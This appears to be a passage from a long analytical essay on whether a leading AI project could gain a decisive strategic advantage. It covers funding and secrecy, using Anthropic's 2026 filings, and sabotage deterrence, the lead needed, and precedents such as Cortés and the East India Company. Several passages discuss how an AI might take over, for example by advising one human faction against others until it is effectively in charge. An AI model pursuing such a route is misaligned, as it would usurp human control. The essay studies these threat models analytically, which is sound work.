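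Kokotajlo agreed that hoarding technology loses in the long run, but thought a project might not need that long. He thought a leading project could live on money from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years. DeepMind, for example, had never made a profit at that point and was losing roughly a billion dollars a year for its parent company. He expected rich investors to fund a project that seemed only a few years from human-level AI. Companies sometimes hoard technology even in very competitive industries, and armed forces do it routinely.

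The computer engineer Wei Dai, who also commented on the post, questioned whether anyone could afford to keep its advances to itself in a rapidly growing economy. Dai guessed that if AI were speeding up growth as much as Christiano's slogan implies, at least a tenth of world output would go into AI research, perhaps mostly into hardware. Even Google couldn't invest on that scale without earning some of it back quickly. Kokotajlo took Christiano's point to be that whoever could afford the leading project in one year would be relatively poor three years later, unless the project had been selling its technology. He found this plausible and wanted someone to analyse it further.

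A rough calculation shows when the objection is strong. Suppose the economy grew by 2% a year during the Industrial Revolution, and a project's backers set aside a fixed sum at the start. The table shows how much of its original share of the economy that sum keeps.

| Speed compared with the Industrial Revolution | Economy doubles every | Value kept after 30 years' worth of progress | Value kept after five calendar years |
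|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 35 years | 55% | 91% |
| 10 times | 3.5 years | 55% (after 3 years) | 37% |
| 100 times | 18 weeks | 55% (after 16 weeks) | 0.005% |

At 100 times the old pace, a fund meant to last five years would soon be worth almost nothing. But a project at that pace would make 30 years' worth of progress in about four months, and its backers would still have more than half their relative wealth by then. The objection therefore applies to a project that has to keep its secrets while the economy doubles many times, but not to one that has to keep them for only a single doubling.

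Kokotajlo also suggested that AI might speed up AI research well before it changed the wider economy, in which case the backers would not become poor. Wei Dai replied that this would happen only if progress depended more on insights than on computing power, and if projects were farsighted enough to give up short-term profits. He was unsure about the first condition and thought the second was false.

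### Who pays for the computing now

In October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering. The table gives the company's own figures, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) and The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
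| Spending on computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| That spending as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Cash flow from operations | −$1.5 billion | +$3.9 billion |

In 2025 investors were still paying for much of Anthropic's computing, as DeepMind's parent company had paid for DeepMind's losses. By 2026 revenue from customers easily covered the computing bill. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that arose because its notes that convert into shares became more valuable as the company did.

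Anthropic could still survive for some time without customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its money on hand at $131 billion. The share sale in November brought in about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Operating costs were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, so at that rate the combined $210 billion or so would last about six years.

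Costs are unlikely to stay at that level, because the computing bill nearly quadrupled in a year. If total costs were $34 billion in the first year and quadrupled every year after that, the money would run out soon after the end of the second year. Anthropic has also committed to future payments of as much as $807 billion over ten years, some of them conditional, according to a New York Times tally cited by the Indian Express. But a project without customers would have lower costs, because it would not need computers to serve them.

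Two years or more of secrecy therefore looks affordable, but investors gave Anthropic much of this money while its revenue was growing fourteenfold in a year. They might not have given it to a company that sold nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, according to press reports. That would cover about one month of Anthropic's operating costs at the rate of the first half of 2026.

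Rich parent companies also have limited funds. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares. It also describes a worldwide fall in technology stocks as investors began to doubt that spending on data centres would pay off quickly.

A leader that stopped selling would also send its customers to its rivals. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Rivals that took over even half of that business could spend the proceeds on catching up. Kokotajlo's own *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists other advantages that a leader might lose by keeping its advances secret. A project known to be ahead attracts staff and investment more easily, and a product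 with more users may bring in more data to improve it.

The 2019 premise needs revising. DeepMind's losses showed that a rich parent company would tolerate an unprofitable laboratory, but DeepMind published much of its research during those years, so the losses were never good evidence that anyone would pay for secrecy. Spending has also grown, and in six months Anthropic spent about 17 times what Kokotajlo said DeepMind was losing in a year. A project that kept its advances to itself from the beginning would now struggle to reach the front. A company could more plausibly take the lead by selling products, build up a financial reserve, and then stop sharing its advances.

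Nolan reports that a special class of shares leaves power with Anthropic's seven founders, so its managers might be able to keep its advances in-house over shareholders' objections. Its business partners would be harder to ignore. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Nearly half its revenue comes through their marketplaces. If Anthropic stopped selling, these companies would lose their share of the sales while still supplying the computers that might let it overtake them.

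### Selling the answers and keeping the method

Wei Dai thought Kokotajlo could make a stronger argument. A company can sell what its technology does without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. An AI developer could do the same by selling AI services but no hardware or software that people could copy. It might also stop customers from using the services for AI research. Kokotajlo liked the suggestion.

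Leading developers now work much like this. A customer sends text or files to Claude and pays for the answer, but never receives the model's weights or learns how Anthropic trained it. Anthropic can therefore earn billions of dollars a month while keeping most of its methods secret. Rivals can still partly get around this secrecy by training their own models on a model's answers, which is called distillation, though a developer can withhold its best models.

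Developers also can't fully control who their customers are. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. That would be roughly $2 billion in nine months. The estimate covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't measure copying by competitors.

Christiano asked how a project that kept its technology private would differ from all the other companies that keep theirs private and charge people to use it. Kokotajlo answered that it wouldn't. They disagreed less on this point than it first appeared, since both could accept a leader that sells services while keeping its methods private.

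The harder case is a service that can do AI research. A rival that rents it speeds up its own work, even without learning how it was built. Wei Dai's restriction would prevent this, but the leader would lose some of its most valuable business, and would lose more as AI research took up more of the economy. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that AI that improves AI is the company's core business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the leader's strongest reasons to sell and to withhold apply to the same ability.

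### A government as the backer

Kokotajlo imagined a government that taxes an economy booming on publicly available AI and spends the revenue on a closed project. The project can use every public discovery as well as its own secret ones, and its budget grows with the economy. Competitors can't outgrow it through sales, because some of their earnings fund it. He thought a decisive strategic advantage was significantly more likely with a state involved than with a private company alone.

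A large state could raise the money. American output is about $30 trillion a year, so a tax of 1% of that would raise about $300 billion, nearly nine times Anthropic's annual rate of spending in early 2026. But the government could not tax foreign competitors in the same way. A closed American project would still have to stay ahead of Chinese companies that kept selling their products, or of a Chinese state project funded by its own taxes.

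In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, reports that the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the commission for citing no evidence that China's government was seeking such a system to gain a decisive advantage. In early 2025 Mateusz found that the Chinese leadership seemed more interested in particular uses of AI than in AGI. An American programme might therefore prompt China to start the rival programme it was meant to beat. The proposal shows that the idea had official supporters, but it was only a recommendation and doesn't show that a government had committed money.

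Few countries could afford to be superpowers in the age of AI. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects it to take investment comparable to what the United States and the Soviet Union spent on nuclear weapons infrastructure. His estimate includes the mass production of drones as well as AI.

### Followers that join forces

Rivals that can't match a leader separately might match it by pooling their ideas. In the earlier example of ten projects, pooling would give each of the nine rivals 96 usable ideas a year, compared with the leader's 57.

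Kokotajlo objected that the leader would get the pooled ideas too. One company can keep its trade secrets from everyone else, he argued, but a coalition as broad as the world economy could hardly keep its secrets from one powerful company, because some of the many people in it would leak or sell them. To cut the leader off, the coalition would need something close to a universal embargo, and a group with enough political power to impose one could simply shut the leader down or take it over.

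Christiano asked why the leader should be able to spy on others more easily than they could spy on it. He also doubted that the protection companies gain by cutting themselves off usually makes up for the trade they lose. Kokotajlo thought secrecy would become more valuable because AI would advance much faster than the ability to steal it.

The ten-project example suggests that a coalition could stay ahead of the leader despite many leaks. The nine rivals keep 45 ideas a year from the leader. If half of those leaked, the leader would have about 80 usable ideas to the coalition's 96, and would need 39 of the 45 to draw level. This assumes that the rivals all discover different things. Projects with similar designs often make the same discoveries, and then pooling adds much less.

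A coalition could guard its secrets better by letting fewer people see them. Kokotajlo expected that this would give control to a few people, such as the chief executives and boards of the member companies. With one group directing the research, the coalition would then be a single project and might become the dominant one. Christiano expected coalitions to look much more like today's world economy, but with more inequality and a smaller share of income going to workers.

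A closed coalition would be difficult to form. Kokotajlo noted that the countries ranked second to tenth in power could together beat the strongest, but they don't normally unite against it. He thought AI projects would more likely form two or three alliances of nearly equal strength. That would prevent any one alliance from dominating, but it would leave far fewer independent projects than a distributed takeoff normally implies.

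A leader can also recruit allies. Mateusz describes Amodei's proposal for an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in AI and then shares the benefits with countries that support it. If this worked, many governments might have some say in how the coalition used its power, but countries outside it would face much the same imbalance as they would with a single dominant state.

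Rivals can also hurt a leader by refusing to supply it, even if they do no research together. Anthropic, for example, depends on computing power from Amazon and Google, which compete with it. But both companies also own part of Anthropic, so cutting it off would reduce the value of their own investments.

### Threats of sabotage

States could try to stop a leader by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. A successful rival could threaten everyone else, and so could its AI if the rival lost control of it. A state might secretly interfere with training runs or physically destroy data centres. The paper predicted that the threat of such attacks would discourage anyone from making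 the attempt, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation discourages a first strike, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Rival states would certainly have a motive for sabotage. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example. But a threat of sabotage works only if the state making it can tell when to act and can do enough damage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* examines what would have to change for this kind of deterrence to work. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is sceptical of the whole approach.

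AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China can't watch each other's AI development closely enough to know when to act. Either might miss the advance that gives the other dominance, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack without cause.

Outsiders would find it even harder to judge the progress of a leader that keeps its advances to itself. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the software inside has improved. METR needed about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff to estimate how much the company's progress had accelerated. A foreign intelligence service might steal some of the same information, but it would have to do so repeatedly and quickly enough to act on it.

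Better security could also rule out the milder forms of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert interference, deterrence would rest entirely on threats of missile strikes, which it considers dangerously unstable. A government might hesitate to start a war over a project whose progress it couldn't measure, and a leader that expected this might continue its project.

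Threats between states also do little to help competitors in the leader's own country. If one American company pulled far ahead, the others could not threaten its data centres. They would have to turn to regulators, the courts or a government willing to take over the project.

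## How large a lead would have to be

A project could keep its methods secret, fund its work and stay ahead of every rival, but still have too small a lead to dominate them. Kokotajlo tried to estimate the necessary lead from the history of war. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have taken over the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If so, a great power that got 30 years ahead of all the others during the industrial era could have conquered them. In practice, a few other countries always stayed close to the leader and kept it in check.

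At the 10 to 100 times faster pace in Christiano's slogan, thirty years of progress would fit into 0.3 to 3 years, so Kokotajlo thought a lead of that length might be enough. But a thirty-year lead may not have been enough for a great power, and even if it was, an AI project starts out much smaller.

### Rating countries like chess players

To compare countries that never fought each other, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

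1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

An Elo gap of 400 points gives the stronger side an expected score of 0.91, or about a 90% chance of winning if we ignore draws. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany was about 400 points stronger than Poland in 1939. He put the rest of the world about 300 points above Germany and its allies in 1941, which implies an 85% chance that the rest of the world would win, as it did. He also thought the Germany of 1939 was probably about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910.

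The ratings make his judgements precise, but they aren't evidence for them. Chess ratings are based on the results of many games, whereas countries fight few wars and never fight countries from earlier periods. Giving each country a single rating also means assuming that it is equally strong against every kind of opponent. Britain's navy, for example, gave it great power over islands and ports but much less over the interior of Asia.

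### Warships, aircraft and the world of 1910

Kokotajlo's clearest examples were naval. He wrote that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that newer ships made those steamships obsolete about a decade later. By "obsolete" he meant roughly that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together.

In March 1862, during the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two of the Union's wooden warships in an afternoon, while most of their shot bounced off its armour. The Union's own ironclad, the *Monitor*, arrived that night, and the two fought to a draw the next day. The *Virginia* had an enormous advantage over older ships, as Kokotajlo's claim would suggest, but it lost its advantage over the Union as soon as the Union had an ironclad too. His claim about defeating a whole fleet is a little too strong, because even an invulnerable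 ship runs out of coal and shells.

Aircraft improved even faster. Kokotajlo thought that in a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, only a shortage of ammunition would limit the newer side. The Sopwith Camel, a leading British fighter of 1917, had a top speed of about 115 miles an hour. The American F-86 Sabre, which first flew in 1947, was more than five times as fast.

A commenter on his post drew a different lesson from the battleship era. Once someone introduced a better design, every country with suitable shipyards switched to it and the arms race started over. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad, *Gloire*, in November 1859, and Britain launched the larger *Warrior* 13 months later. The commenter expected a lasting gap to come from being able to build a new technology rather than from knowing its design. For AI, this would mean that a rival with plenty of chips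 could quickly catch up on methods.

A 30-year lead could be decisive even if, as this objection holds, it is hard to get. A fleet 30 years ahead of its rivals could have beaten them before their shipyards caught up. But if the leader's advantage consists only of designs, its rivals may need much less than 30 years to catch up.

Kokotajlo also pointed to colonialism. He thought any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers hadn't resisted. But some countries managed to resist on their own, partly by acquiring the same technology. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 with the help of imported rifles, and Japan built a modern navy and beat Russia in 1905. A power with a large technological lead could therefore still lose if its opponents bought or copied enough of its technology.

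### Fuel for Germany, and a government for Afghanistan

The comparison with 1910 depends on Germany's supplies as well as its weapons. One commenter argued that the German army of 1939 would have collapsed in 1910 because it relied on a world economy that didn't exist yet. The commenter said that Germany's reserves of fuel and ammunition were too small to finish conquering Europe, and that the industry of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of the right quality. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before running out and then used the industry there. When the commenter insisted that the tanks would run out of fuel first, Kokotajlo said that this might be right and that he was only an "armchair general".

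Oil statistics partly support the commenter. Germany used about 44 million barrels in 1938, before the war began. The world produced roughly 330 million barrels in 1910, so the oil existed, but about two-thirds of it came from the United States. Germany would have had to capture or buy distant oilfields and build refineries for aviation fuel. But most of the army still marched and used horses to pull its supplies, and Europe had plenty of horses in 1910.

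A leading AI project would depend on outside suppliers in a similar way. However advanced its software became, it would have to run on chips that today's factories can produce. The project might design much better chips, but it would need time and other people's machinery to make them. A software lead equal to 30 years of progress is therefore a smaller advantage than the one Kokotajlo imagined for Germany, which would have arrived in 1910 with its tanks and aircraft already built.

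The same commenter cited the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 as a real war fought across a technological gap of about the right size. Most of the serious weapons in the country were left over from the Soviet war there, which ended in 1989. The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months. In 2019 the commenter nevertheless called the invasion a political defeat, and the Taliban retook the country two years later. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

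The war in Afghanistan suggests that winning battles takes a smaller lead than ruling a country afterwards. An Elo rating for war measures only the ability to win battles. American voters could also decide that the war wasn't worth continuing, and an AI or a ruthless government might not give up for that reason. But a project that wanted to dominate the world would have to keep people in many countries obedient at the same time, or at least prevent them from organising against it.

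### A project's size at the start

Kokotajlo based his 30-year figure on the world's strongest countries, which already had a large share of its wealth and weapons. Another commenter pointed out that the necessary lead depends on this starting size. An AI project with a budget of a billion dollars a year was about 1/100,000 the size of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match it. If a project came within three doublings of taking over the world, most of what needed explaining would be how it got that far. In 2014, Christiano estimated that a billion-dollar team would have to become 10,000 times as productive, which is about 13 doublings.

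The leading projects are much larger now. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and the table compares several sums with it.

| | Amount per year | Fraction of world output | Doublings needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI project in the 2019 comment | $1 billion | 1/100,000 | 17 |
| Anthropic's operating costs, at the rate of early 2026 | $34 billion | 1/3,500 | 12 |
| Anthropic's revenue, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 1/1,800 | 11 |
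| A government project funded by 1% of American output | $300 billion | 1/400 | 9 |
| The whole American economy | $30 trillion | 1/4 | 2 |

In seven years, a leading AI company has completed about a third of the revenue doublings needed to match world output. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in the year to mid-2026, or nearly four doublings, and at that rate it would equal world output in about three years. Anthropic can't keep growing that fast because its customers would run out of money. Its main competitors have also grown quickly, so much of its growth reflects the industry's growth rather than a lead over other companies.

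Revenue roughly measures what a company can buy, but comparing it with world output exaggerates the company's size. World output counts only the value that each business adds, while revenue includes the money a company passes on to suppliers. Revenue also doesn't measure military force, political influence or the ability to break into other people's computers. And a company with a small share of output can control something that everyone else needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

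The 30-year claim depends heavily on things other than size. An economy growing at 2% a year expands by only about 80% in 30 years, so a great power with a 30-year lead would have owed most of its advantage to better weapons and organisation. If only output mattered, a company that needed 11 doublings would need a lead of about 385 years at that growth rate. At 10 to 100 times the pace, the lead would shrink to between four and 39 years, still more than ten times Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years. His range could be enough for a company only if better technology can make up for being more than a thousand times smaller than the world it has to overcome.

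Kokotajlo accepted that the figure should change with size and said he needed to think about how much. He thought the Estonia of 2020 could probably take over the world of 1920, but he was less sure about the world of 1970. Even the 1920 case seems doubtful. Estonia has about 1.3 million people and buys most of its weapons abroad, so it would have a worse version of Germany's supply problem. Its scientific knowledge would be extremely valuable in 1920, but Estonia would need other countries' factories to use it.

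A company would have the same difficulty. One reader asked whether a company, rather than a country, could gain a decisive strategic advantage by travelling back 30 years. A chip designer that went from 2025 to 1995 would have plans for chips that no factory could make. It could still become very rich by selling designs suited to the factories of the time, but it would have to work with those factories' owners and the governments that taxed them.

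The commenter who raised the problem of size found a takeover by a large country less interesting, because the distinctive worry about AI is that something tiny might take over the world. Another participant disagreed, saying that an AI-enabled takeover of the world by the United States would be serious even though the country was already powerful. On that view, the table's last two rows are the ones to worry about, and they require far fewer doublings than the others.

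### Three expeditions

Kokotajlo denied that income is a good measure of how close a group is to taking over. He estimated that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income, yet Cortés ruled it within three years. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes this and two similar cases from the early sixteenth century.

| Commander | His own force | Opponents | Outcome |
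|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, in 1519 | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers, in 1532 | The Inca empire, which was much larger | Captured the emperor at their first meeting; Spanish control was complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 European soldiers | Several states around the Indian Ocean | Captured ports including Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 |

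In Kokotajlo's view, none of these conquerors had overwhelming technology. The Spaniards had steel, horses and gunpowder, but their guns were slow and their soldiers could be killed. He doubted that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He attributed much of the difference to skill in strategy and diplomacy. The Spaniards and Portuguese had practice at invading unfamiliar places, while their opponents had no experience of such invaders. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor much as Cortés had captured the Aztec one.

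Kokotajlo thought an AI might have a similar advantage. It might need only better software for flying drones, defending against missiles, analysing intelligence and persuading people. He thought an AI somewhat better than the rest might be able to take over a world already full of AI systems under human control.

Afonso's campaign is a useful example because his opponents had gunpowder too, and sometimes more cannons than he did. But he wanted to control trade by holding ports, which is much easier than ruling the countries behind them, and Portuguese ships gave him a real advantage at sea. He also fell short of his goal. Kokotajlo wrote that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but Afonso's attack that year on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed, and merchants kept using the Red Sea route.

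Looking only at successful conquerors could exaggerate how often small forces win. Kokotajlo answered that three such victories within a few decades, by people from one small region, could hardly be a coincidence. When a listener asked about failed attempts after the talk published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he guessed that about half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led a Spanish force that tried to arrest Cortés in 1520, was one of those who failed. He landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, and only four members of the expedition eventually reached Mexico. He had the same kind of equipment as Cortés and comparable experience, so these advantages didn't reliably produce an empire.

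### Allies and disease

Cortés started with 500 men. By Kokotajlo's own figures, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies at the final assault on Tenochtitlan in 1521. His army had grown at least 160-fold in about two years, and nearly all of that growth came from people who already lived in Mexico and had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs.

Historians have given these allies a central role in the conquest. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall disputes the idea that a handful of exceptional Spaniards conquered the Americas. He argues that native allies usually far outnumbered the Spaniards and that Cortés followed methods the Spanish had already used in the Caribbean. The archaeologist David Carballo, in *Collision of Worlds* (2020), likewise emphasises the role of Tlaxcala, a state that had long resisted the Aztecs and became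 Cortés's most important ally. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably have thought they were using the Spaniards to win their long war with the Aztecs.

Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the emperor whose forces had driven them out of the city that summer. An epidemic had struck the Inca empire before Pizarro arrived, and the death of its ruler set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. One reader argued that disease was the main reason for the conquests and that the technological advantage explained little.

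Kokotajlo answered that no plague had helped Afonso. He argued that disease could have reduced the Aztecs' strength by at most 90%, which would still have left Cortés facing an empire vastly stronger than his own force. The reader thought a society that had lost nine-tenths of its people would hardly function. But central Mexico lost most of its population over the following century, partly in great epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576, so the reader's argument fits later Spanish rule better than the war of 1521. Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies. Kokotajlo briefly limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then removed the limit after reading three history books.

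Kokotajlo also treated the allies as support for his argument. In his 2020 talk, he described conquest as a diplomatic process in which someone persuades people to obey. A conqueror doesn't have to defeat all rivals at once, because each victory can bring allies for the next battle. An AI could do the same by advising one group of people in its conflicts with others until the AI was effectively in charge. It would then need only enough of an advantage to be worth having as an ally, which is much less than it would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined.

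A project might start with a hundredth of the strength it needs and recruit allies to supply the rest, as Cortés did. But other countries would also have AI advisers, which could warn them about the plan and offer help of their own. The Aztecs' enemies knew almost nothing about Spain or what the Spaniards had done elsewhere, whereas governments today can study the leading AI companies and know the history of Cortés's conquest.

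The Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status for a long time, but Spain ended up ruling Mexico, partly because more Spaniards kept arriving while disease reduced the native population. A leading AI project with enough chips could add copies of its system as Spain added settlers, but its human allies would not be dying in the meantime. The conquest is therefore better evidence that a small group can break up an existing order than that it will end up in charge.

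Recruiting allies also has limits. A participant in the discussion after the talk noted that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million and split within a generation. If conquest always made further conquest easier, one empire should eventually have absorbed the world. Distance, language and quarrels between heirs made large empires harder to hold together. An AI that could run many copies of itself might avoid some of these problems, if the copies stayed loyal to one another.

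The East India Company is a closer match for an AI developer, because it was a private business. In 1757 its officer Robert Clive won the Battle of Plassey with about 3,000 men against an army of around 50,000, after secretly winning over one of the opposing commanders. By 1765 the Company had the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it went on to conquer much of India. So a company can take over states far larger than itself, but this conquest took most of a century, with help from the British navy and army. In 1858 the British government took the Company's territories away.

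### From capability to power

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a lead in AI capability would quickly become a lead in power. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. They expect the last step to take decades in many fields, because organisations have to change how they work and are rightly careful where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production around electric motors. On this view, an AI can be far more capable than its rivals and still have little effect on the world, because people decide what it is allowed to do.

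However, slow adoption wouldn't affect everyone equally. A project that used its AI mainly for its own research would have only one organisation to change. A government willing to take risks could also adopt AI faster than cautious rivals with equally good systems. In 1940 France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, and many of them were better armed, yet Germany used its tanks more effectively and defeated France in six weeks. Germany won decisively with little or no technological lead, so in war a difference in how well each side uses a technology can matter more than a difference in the technology itself.

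Researchers at Forethought have considered a slower and more peaceful route, in which one country outgrows the rest of the world. If all economies grow at the same steady percentage, their shares of world output never change. But if AI and robots let larger economies grow faster, a country that starts ahead will take a growing share. Suppose an economy of size 1 starts growing at 10% a year and one of size 2 at 20%, and each growth rate rises in proportion to the economy's size. After four years the larger economy would reach size 10 and the smaller one about 1.7.

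This result depends on the two economies being separate. The American economy is the largest in the world at market prices, but it's only about a third as large as all the others together. If the other countries traded freely and shared their technology, they might behave like a single economy three times the size of the American one, and outgrow it instead. They would be more vulnerable if the United States led in AI and they kept their own advances from one another. Similarly, whether Kokotajlo's leading project can pull ahead of rivals that together do much more research depends on whether those rivals share their advances with one another.

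Economic size would not give a country control over states with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, yet its weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. The leading country would need to stop such a state from retaliating, or persuade it not to. In a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined how AI might help a country find or disable its rivals' nuclear forces. They concluded that AI was unlikely to remove the threat of retaliation altogether, because an attacker would have to succeed against nearly every weapon at once and the defender could adapt.

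How large a lead must be to be useful also depends on what the leader already has. One reader of Kokotajlo's post imagined an AI that was good at planning a nuclear war but otherwise unremarkable. Many companies might be able to build it, but only the few countries with large nuclear arsenals could gain much from it. A small lead held by one of those governments might therefore be more dangerous than a much larger one held by a company.

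A leader might have a large enough advantage without knowing it. The commenter who raised Afghanistan expected several AI systems to have a decisive strategic advantage at different times during a gradual takeoff, but to let the chance pass because they were unsure of winning. The commenter also saw no reason why two systems couldn't have one at once, much as the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other. Kokotajlo liked this suggestion. By Bostrom's definition, though, a side that can destroy its rival but not survive the retaliation doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage, because it could not go on to dominate anyone.
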